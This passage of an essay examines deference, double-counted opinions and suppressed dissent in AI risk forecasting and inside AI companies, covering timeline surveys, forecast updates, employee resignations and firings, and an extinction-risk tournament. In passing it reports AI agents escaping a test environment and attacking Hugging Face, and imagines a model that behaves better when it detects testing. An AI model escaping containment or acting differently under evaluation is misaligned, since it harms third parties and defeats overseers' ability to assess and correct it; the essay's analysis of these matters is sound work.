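The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The interviewer asked directly about mistakes, which invited criticism, and counted only people who raised a subject, so the other 13 didn't necessarily disagree with the four. Members could also have picked up from one another the opinion that they don't think for themselves enough. The sample favored variety and people who were easy to reach. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and several interviewees criticized. All 17 interviewees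 took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

A survey gives more direct evidence about deference. In October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* raised the worry that everything the community knew about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level) came from perhaps ten people. The post invited readers to name the three people they deferred to most, in order. *Deference on AI timelines* reports the answers of 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

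The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own view, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Next came Christiano, Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky, each about twice as common as any remaining answer. Giving more points to people's first choices didn't change this pattern much. The survey's organizers also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and a report by Cotra because their views rested on similar assumptions. They named the group after Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, so the opinions that many members relied on had links to the field's main funder.

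The results are therefore fairly concentrated, but members who only copied ten people would not name themselves so often. They may have exaggerated their independence, since, as one commenter noted, people might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. Another commenter suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often. The respondents were also all volunteers, and they weren't asked how much weight they gave to each person. Forecasts have changed a great deal since 2022, and members probably trust different people now.

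### How one opinion gets counted several times

Suppose Priya spends a year studying whether AI will pass some milestone within five years, and puts the chance at 60 percent. Nine colleagues have thought about it only briefly, and each would say 20 percent on their own. After hearing her estimate, each gives it the same weight as their own and arrives at 40 percent.

A newcomer named Omar then asks all ten what they believe:

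| | Priya | Each of her nine colleagues | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| All-things-considered belief | 60% | 40% | 42% |

If they give Omar their all-things-considered beliefs, he hears an average of 42 percent and assumes that Priya accounts for 10 percent of it. She actually accounts for 55 percent of it, 10 percent through her own answer and 45 percent through her colleagues' answers. Each colleague's own thinking accounts for only 5 percent.

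The average is also less reliable than it looks. If the errors in the ten impressions are independent and equally large, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of a single error times the sum of the squared weights. Here that sum is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, so Omar has the equivalent of about three independent opinions instead of ten.

The 42 percent figure may still be better than 24 percent, because Priya did the research and may deserve more than half the weight. But Omar doesn't know he is giving her that much. If his own impression is also 20 percent and he counts himself as one voice among 11, he ends up at 40 percent, and the next newcomer hears 11 people who nearly agree.

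Mistakes also become harder to correct. Suppose Priya finds an error in her work and lowers her estimate to 30 percent. Colleagues who remember that half of their estimate came from her will move to 25 percent. Those who have forgotten will stay at 40, and Priya may take their firmness as a sign that she has overcorrected.

A commenter on the 2022 post described a case of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. They believed it because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who counted these people's views as separate forecasts would have been much too confident at the time.

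### Stating impressions separately

The 2022 post recommends that people say whose views they are relying on. In one of its model answers, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's forecasting framework and arrived at 2030, but hasn't studied the framework closely enough to know whether they accept it. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In a third, the speaker has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. With answers like these, Omar could have traced much of the agreement back to Priya, and her colleagues could still have planned their careers around 40 percent.

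People find it hard to keep their impressions separate from their all-things-considered beliefs. By the usual definition, people aren't deferring if they examine an argument and find it convincing. But a commenter on the post observed that people filter arguments before passing them on. Friends may share five technical reasons to expect powerful AI soon without mentioning the objections, and a listener may accept those reasons partly out of trust in the friends. The listener will then sincerely describe the resulting belief as an independent impression.

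Asking people for their impressions therefore prevents the same opinion from being counted repeatedly. But people who put their own numbers into Cotra's framework will still share any error in the framework, just as the engineers shared the error in their flood table.

Members also disagree about how much deference is reasonable. *Dangers of deference*, also from 2022, accepts that deferring often makes sense, since other people know more about most things. But someone who copies an opinion without its reasoning can't tell how to act on it in detail or how to revise it when the facts change. A group whose members defer to one another will also leave many possibilities unexplored. These problems get worse when people defer to whoever already has the most followers.

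One reply was that borrowing beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they borrow from mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Newcomers who followed that advice would have stayed away from the AI safety community, because, according to Krueger, most academics regarded its concerns as "very fringe" until quite recently.

Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on a person's role. Researchers who hope to discover something new should be wary of deferring on their own subject, and should let trusted colleagues influence what they investigate more than what they conclude. This seems right, and it fits the distinction between searching widely and estimating accurately. An official with one afternoon to spend on the question has little choice but to defer, though they can still ask each adviser where a figure came from.

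### A forecast that moved all at once

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

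The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had appeared five days earlier. METR had studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

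People who respond separately to the same news will also move in the same direction, so the joint shift doesn't by itself show that the authors influenced one another. The size of each person's move is more informative. Suppose Ines gives a milestone a 10 percent chance and Jonas gives it 40. Both then read a report that should multiply their odds by four, moving Ines to 31 percent and Jonas to 73. His odds should still be six times hers. If they both ended up at 50 percent, either they disagreed about how strong the evidence was or they had influenced each other.

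Lifland and colleagues disagreed about the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, with individual estimates ranging from 35 to 65 percent. The odds at the top of that range are more than three times those at the bottom. Applying the test properly would require comparing this gap with their earlier estimates for the same event.

People who already expected the news should also change their views less than people it surprised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had moved many people toward shorter timelines but had changed his own views only slightly, because he had already revised them substantially. METR's own team, by contrast, had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that its expectations shaped its findings.

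The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions, which would be less likely if its members only reinforced one another's alarm. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The group also checks its past predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Colleagues who build models together can still influence one another, whether their forecasts get longer or shorter.

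Even if all the authors judged the report separately, they depended heavily on one source. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers outside METR couldn't examine it, so they had to defer to METR on this point. The authors compared several forecasting methods, most of which pointed to 2027, but these methods also overlapped. One used METR's estimate directly, and another extended a trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the same trend and also projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

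Someone who followed the news that week could therefore have heard similar warnings from METR, the AI Futures Project and Todd without hearing three independent judgments. Kokotajlo was among the people that respondents to the 2022 survey deferred to most. Cotra, who topped that list, now works at METR and wrote that AI had probably already accelerated Anthropic's research dramatically. Other forecasters use the AI Futures Project as a reference point. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first described their forecasts by saying which of its authors they were closer to, then changed their answer after thinking harder.

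Forecasters could easily have followed a better procedure by reading METR's report and recording new estimates before they read anyone else's reaction, as the groups in Buenos Aires wrote down their answers before talking. At least this forecast can be checked soon, since it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether AI has replaced the best human researchers.

### Disputes inside and outside the community

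The community has argued in public for a long time. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over how abruptly AI progress would speed up. The FAR AI interviewer found more disagreement than expected, even in a sample of 17:

| Claim | Leaned toward it | Leaned against it |
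|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's large language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could take over the world | 7 | 2 |
| AI will improve very suddenly once it can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. Interviewees also disagreed about strategy. Five thought it was probably bad that people worried about AI safety had helped to found OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, while another thought OpenAI might have done good by making the public familiar with AI. Several dismissed MIRI's theoretical research, but Evan Hubinger defended it, arguing that nobody had capable AI models to experiment on when MIRI did most of the work.

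Critics of short timelines have also used the community's own forum. In the discussion of *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one participant said they had messaged prominent people who worry about AI to offer them bets, without success. This reluctance isn't good evidence of hidden doubt, because someone who expects the world to change completely within a few years has little use for winnings that arrive afterward.

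These disputes are strong evidence that a few leaders don't dictate everyone's opinions. They are weaker evidence that members judged independently whether AI is dangerous at all, since people who thought it wasn't seldom joined. Even members who disagree sharply about how an AI takeover would happen may have learned to take the possibility seriously from the same books.

Skeptical circles have similar problems. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the AI safety community to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who reacts that way may never examine the arguments, and colleagues who hear only the dismissal may pass it on. The AI safety community can react to skeptics in the same way. A commenter on the 2022 post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of members who become surer that powerful AI is near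 because Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic, says it isn't.

People outside the community can also err in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

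## Dissent inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies see evidence that outside forecasters cannot check, such as the Anthropic data behind METR's estimate. If an employee thinks a model is dangerous but the people deciding whether to release it never hear this, they cannot take that judgment into account, whether they decide by discussion or by averaging independent judgments.

### Four reasons a concern goes no further

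Suppose Elena tests models at an AI company and notices that a new one behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Managers will decide on Thursday whether to release it. Her concern could fail to affect the decision, or to reach anyone who could change it, for four different reasons:

- She doubts her own view. Eight colleagues have seen the same results and seem relaxed, so she concludes that she is probably misreading them.
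- She is confident but afraid. Speaking up might damage her reputation or cost her company shares that she has not yet received.
- Her contract forbids her to tell outsiders. She can complain to her manager, but not to a journalist or an independent expert who might take the concern further.
- She speaks and her managers overrule her. They understand the concern but think the release is worth the risk.

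Of the four, only self-doubt and fear resemble groupthink. They match Asch's distinction between changed minds and changed answers, and they need different remedies. If Elena doubts herself, her company should ask for her written assessment before she learns what her colleagues think. That won't help much if she is afraid, because her name will be on the assessment. She then needs anonymity, or a guarantee that her job and shares are safe. Simultaneous voting, as on the drug committees, also only partly protects a frightened employee, since everyone can see afterward how she voted.

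If a legal barrier keeps an employee from voicing dissent, the contract or the law has to change. If her managers have overruled her objection to a release, a better way of collecting opinions won't help, because they already have her opinion. She could ask them to record their reasons, or appeal to the board or to a regulator with the power to block the release. Over time, an employee who has been overruled three times may not bother to object a fourth time, and her managers may take her silence for agreement.

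### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes his charge that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that both are racing toward AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

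The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but his plan was for the company to keep building.

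Coxon's colleagues and his chief executive largely shared his view of the danger but disagreed about what to do, so sealed estimates of the risk would not have settled the dispute. His case is closest to that of an employee whose managers hear the objection and carry on. It is very different from the Bay of Pigs meetings, where Schlesinger kept quiet and Kennedy's advisers mistook silence for agreement.

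Financial incentives did not keep Jacob Coxon quiet either. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (become his to keep). But a colleague who shared his doubts and waited the two months would not have made the news.

The public agreement that followed doesn't amount to many independent judgments. On September 10, a day after Hubinger's post, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI wrote that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that other AI employees had made similar statements in the preceding weeks. Balesni may well have held that view for years. But people who would have said 12, 30 or 60 percent on their own can all endorse "more than 10 percent", so the repeated figure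 hides how much they differ. When senior colleagues publicly give such estimates, the unpopular opinion may be that the risk is well below 1 percent.

People inside AI companies may also share an assumption that hardly any of them test. Stanciuc observes that everyone involved seems to think a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. If that is wrong, candid discussion of extinction won't reveal the mistake, because people on both sides take it for granted. Longino would expect an outsider to notice it first. Coxon was at least willing to act against the assumption, though by leaving he gave up the chance to argue about it in meetings.

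### A petition that management signed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It followed a July incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", explaining that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They did not call for a pause. The statement soon had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

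Several of the statement's many signers run the companies, so the signatures don't necessarily indicate a revolt. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies endorsed the statement, so an OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with management, at least officially.

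At Meta, signing the joint statement put the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, at odds with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who published an argument against it the same day. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Zuckerberg thought that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was itself more dangerous. Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to use regulation to their own advantage.

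The petition is better evidence of what people were willing to endorse publicly than of what each would have concluded alone, because anyone deciding whether to sign could see which chief scientists already had. John Schulman, a well-known researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. Common knowledge requires public names, since each signer needs to know that the others know. A visible list can also help people who are afraid to speak, as an ally helped Asch's subjects. But it isn't evidence of what the employees who didn't sign thought. Some disagreed, some were presumably busy, and some may have been nervous.

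An earlier letter put more pressure on the signers' own employers. In it, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's refusal to let governments use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, in February 2026.

### Researchers with leverage

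In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Some researchers had also spoken out against a political group that promotes AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million.

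OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has plenty of internal debate and welcomes it, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies also told her that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now expected some regulation whatever they did. These explanations could all be true. The employees are judging their own influence, which people tend to overrate, and a company has reasons not to admit that its staff pushed it into a policy.

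When researchers do have influence, it is largely because they are hard to replace. Companies have offered the most sought-after scientists pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

An employee whom every competitor wants to hire can argue with the company's president at little risk, but a junior tester or program manager usually can't, even if they have noticed something a famous scientist missed. Even a lively debate may therefore resemble the centralized networks in the estimation experiments, where the result depended on whether the central member happened to be right.

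### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they protested publicly, it said on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

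Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she heard that she was fired for accessing an executive's email. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or the attack.

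Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they write, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, roughly so that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept managers informed.

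Much of the dispute is about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

Their record of open criticism doesn't settle why they were fired either. On September 11, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI can point out that it tolerated such remarks, which supports its claim that the firings had another cause. Colleagues may notice instead that the three people fired had been posting about AI safety for weeks.

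The firings could silence people even if OpenAI was right about every violation. An employee who can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals has to avoid everything that might have. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public. OpenAI could reduce the fear by writing down what staff may tell outside auditors, which wouldn't require publishing anyone's personnel file. The three ask OpenAI to do this and to keep its recent promise to embed such auditors in the company.

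OpenAI also canceled the release of its Astra 6.1 model that week after finding it unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, so bad news about a model can evidently influence decisions there. But David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned the same week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

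### Contracts that forbid criticism

Google DeepMind's researchers have been much quieter in public, perhaps partly because of their contracts. In early November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that staff were asking the company to release them from a clause that bars them from criticizing it, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

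Lawyers call such a clause a non-disparagement agreement. It can forbid Elena from saying publicly that her company was careless, even if she reveals none of its secrets. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would allow that criticism, because it protects only secrets such as a model's design.

Google told the *Post* that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and doesn't plan to enforce the agreement after people leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* adds that the company has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee answered that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". A promise not to enforce it also protects employees less than a written release would, because a later manager could change the policy. If Google really doesn't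 plan to enforce the clause, it would give up little by releasing everyone from it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*) and asked for protection from retaliation. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements. Later that year, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

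Differences in contracts make it hard to compare the companies from outside. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people who think a planned release is reckless. If one allows public criticism and the other forbids it, 20 employees might post about the release at the first company and none at the second. A newspaper reader would conclude that the first company is in turmoil and the second is united. The number of public disputes depends on how free people are to speak as well as on how much they disagree. Outsiders mostly learn of disagreements that end in a leak, a letter or a resignation, and rarely hear about objections that managers quickly acted on or that employees never voiced.

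The events of 2026 count heavily against the idea that AI companies suffer from groupthink about whether AI is dangerous. Employees called their own companies' conduct reckless under their own names, and some executives agreed with much of the criticism. Members of a cohesive group under an illusion of unanimity would not criticize it so openly. But we can learn much less from the public quarrels about narrower judgments, such as whether a particular model is ready for release. Companies usually make those judgments in private, and staff may find them harder to dispute because colleagues have spent months on the model.

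### The 82 percent survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the much-repeated figure that 82 percent of surveyed AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. It also reports that 54 percent had done so more than once. As reasons, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted by the industry, and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity. The survey came from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm that benefits when a striking number gets attention.

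The question's wording makes the 82 percent figure sound more alarming than it is. The concern could be about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the figure includes anyone who doubted a chart in a sales presentation and said nothing. The question also covers every meeting a person has ever attended. If people stay silent in 1 percent of meetings, independently each time, then after 170 meetings, or a little over three years of weekly ones, about 82 percent will have done so at least once and 51 percent more than once. The survey's two main figures are therefore compatible with people speaking up 99 percent of the time, but also with people staying silent far more often.

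"AI workers" is also a loose description that could cover a researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. The percentages mean little without the number of people who answered, where they worked and how the agency found them, and they can't be taken to represent the staff of the three or four companies that build the most capable models. At most, the survey makes it plausible that some people keep quiet out of fear, which Asch's experiments had already made likely.

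AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a better survey. It recruits people through channels where it can check their identity and employer, includes questions that only someone inside the relevant organizations could answer, and looks for inconsistent responses afterward. It asks what prevents people from speaking and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. To separate Elena's self-doubt from her fear, the survey would also need to ask what people privately believed when they kept quiet and whether they later changed their minds.

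### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The companies have formal procedures for the most serious judgments. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to both the group and the committee.

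The framework is much clearer about who decides than about how the advisers reach their recommendation. It doesn't specify whether the most senior adviser speaks first or whether the chief executive hears about a minority view. OpenAI could easily apply the lesson of the experiments by having each adviser record a judgment before and after the discussion, and sending both sets of judgments to the chief executive with the recommendation.

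In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which would have called for stronger safeguards. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools built around it.

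Their first answers were less reassuring:

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Employees |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even after three months of improvements to the tools around it | 11 |
| Likely, with good enough tools | 3 |
| Yes, already | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five out of 16 who had said "likely" or "yes". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either had an easier or different standard in mind or thought less of the model on reflection, which reduced the count to zero.

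An important strength of the survey was that people answered individually instead of agreeing on an answer in a meeting. Asking again was also reasonable, and organizers of the IDEA protocol do the same, but they ask everyone. Anthropic followed up only on the answers that would have meant stronger safeguards, so if two of the 11 skeptics had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. An employee who is asked again may sincerely reconsider, or may not want to be the person delaying a release.

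Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers, because outsiders couldn't make this criticism without them. It also warned that such assessments would become more ambiguous as models improved. It could improve the procedure by having someone who doesn't know the first answers question all 16 people, and by reporting both rounds with equal prominence. Even then, their answers would provide less information than those of 16 independent judges, because they use the same model for similar work and all have a stake in the same company.

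A majority of the first answers also favored "unlikely", so a simple vote would have led to the same decision. But like the geologist on the dam panel, the two employees who thought the model could already do the job may have known something the others didn't. Someone should ask dissenters for their evidence before asking whether they want to reconsider.

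## AI risk forecasts made with discussion

The Anthropic employees were judging a model they used every day, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project had tested forecasting teams on ordinary world events, set up a tournament to see whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another.

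### A tournament in four stages

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar dangers. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

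Published accounts differ on which group was larger. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the organizers' paper, quotes a footnote that lists 72 superforecasters and 39 experts as finishing. A commenter on the results gave dropout rates of 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts. These figures imply that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started.

Karger described the procedure in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

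1. Each participant made forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from various fields. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organizers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final revisions.

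Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. The organizers hoped teams would move toward consensus, but each person kept a separate forecast, as in the IDEA protocol.

Each participant estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other threats would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, including some about progress in AI. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction.

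### Paying people to predict one another

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they tried paying bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and Tetlock help run the institute, which published the results.

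Reciprocal scoring means paying people to predict other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version. An organizer randomly divides very accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other team's median judgment. The organizer can score the predictions within days, even if the question is about the next century.

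The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers find prettiest. A clever player of that contest ignores their own taste, whereas Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want their forecasters to report what they think is true. They argue that if both teams are skilled, can't communicate and expect each other to study the question carefully, a forecaster's best guess about the other team's answer is the answer that careful study supports. But if everyone expects everyone else to write down 10 percent without much thought, 10 percent is the winning answer. The rules therefore have to make collusion and low effort impractical or unattractive.

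The method has some experimental support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a study in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive no scoring, rewards based on real outcomes, or rewards based on a form of reciprocal scoring. The reciprocal scoring group was more accurate than the group without scoring and slightly less accurate than the group scored on outcomes, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. It also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the group scored on outcomes. However, the experiment didn't directly test the two-team version, because it was closer to a related method that scores people against a stand-in for the truth.

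Reciprocal scoring can discourage forecasters from using private information. Suppose the water authority appoints a second panel, which has the design file but not the photographs. The geologist believes the risk is 30 percent but expects the second panel's median to be 4 percent. If her penalty is the square of the difference between her answer and that median, she expects to lose 26², or 676, points by writing 30 and none by writing 4. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that the second panel has also found the photographs and settled on 30, her best answer is 17. She therefore gains from using evidence only to the extent that she expects the other panel to have it too.

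Reciprocal scoring thus rewards people for finding evidence that any diligent forecaster would find, but discourages them from letting their answers reflect what only they know. The tournament had two safeguards against this. Participants gave their own forecasts as well as predictions of other people's, so the geologist could have given 30 as her own forecast and 4 as her prediction of the others'. Participants could also earn money by persuading people, which would have given her a reason to show everyone the photographs.

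The institute also found that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are correct. Better judges could be less worried, but the result could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Most of those who finished were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates, so people with low estimates who assumed this would be right more often.

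### Four months of argument

The median answers were far apart on AI and almost identical on natural disasters:

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes lead to human extinction | 0.004% | About the same |

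Karger takes the agreement about natural causes as evidence that the experts weren't simply bad at judging small probabilities. Historical data gave both groups a similar starting point on asteroids, but neither group had comparable data for AI.

The groups disagreed more about the effects of advanced AI than about whether it would arrive. The experts' median arrival date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, both much later than many forecasters now expect. The AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent.

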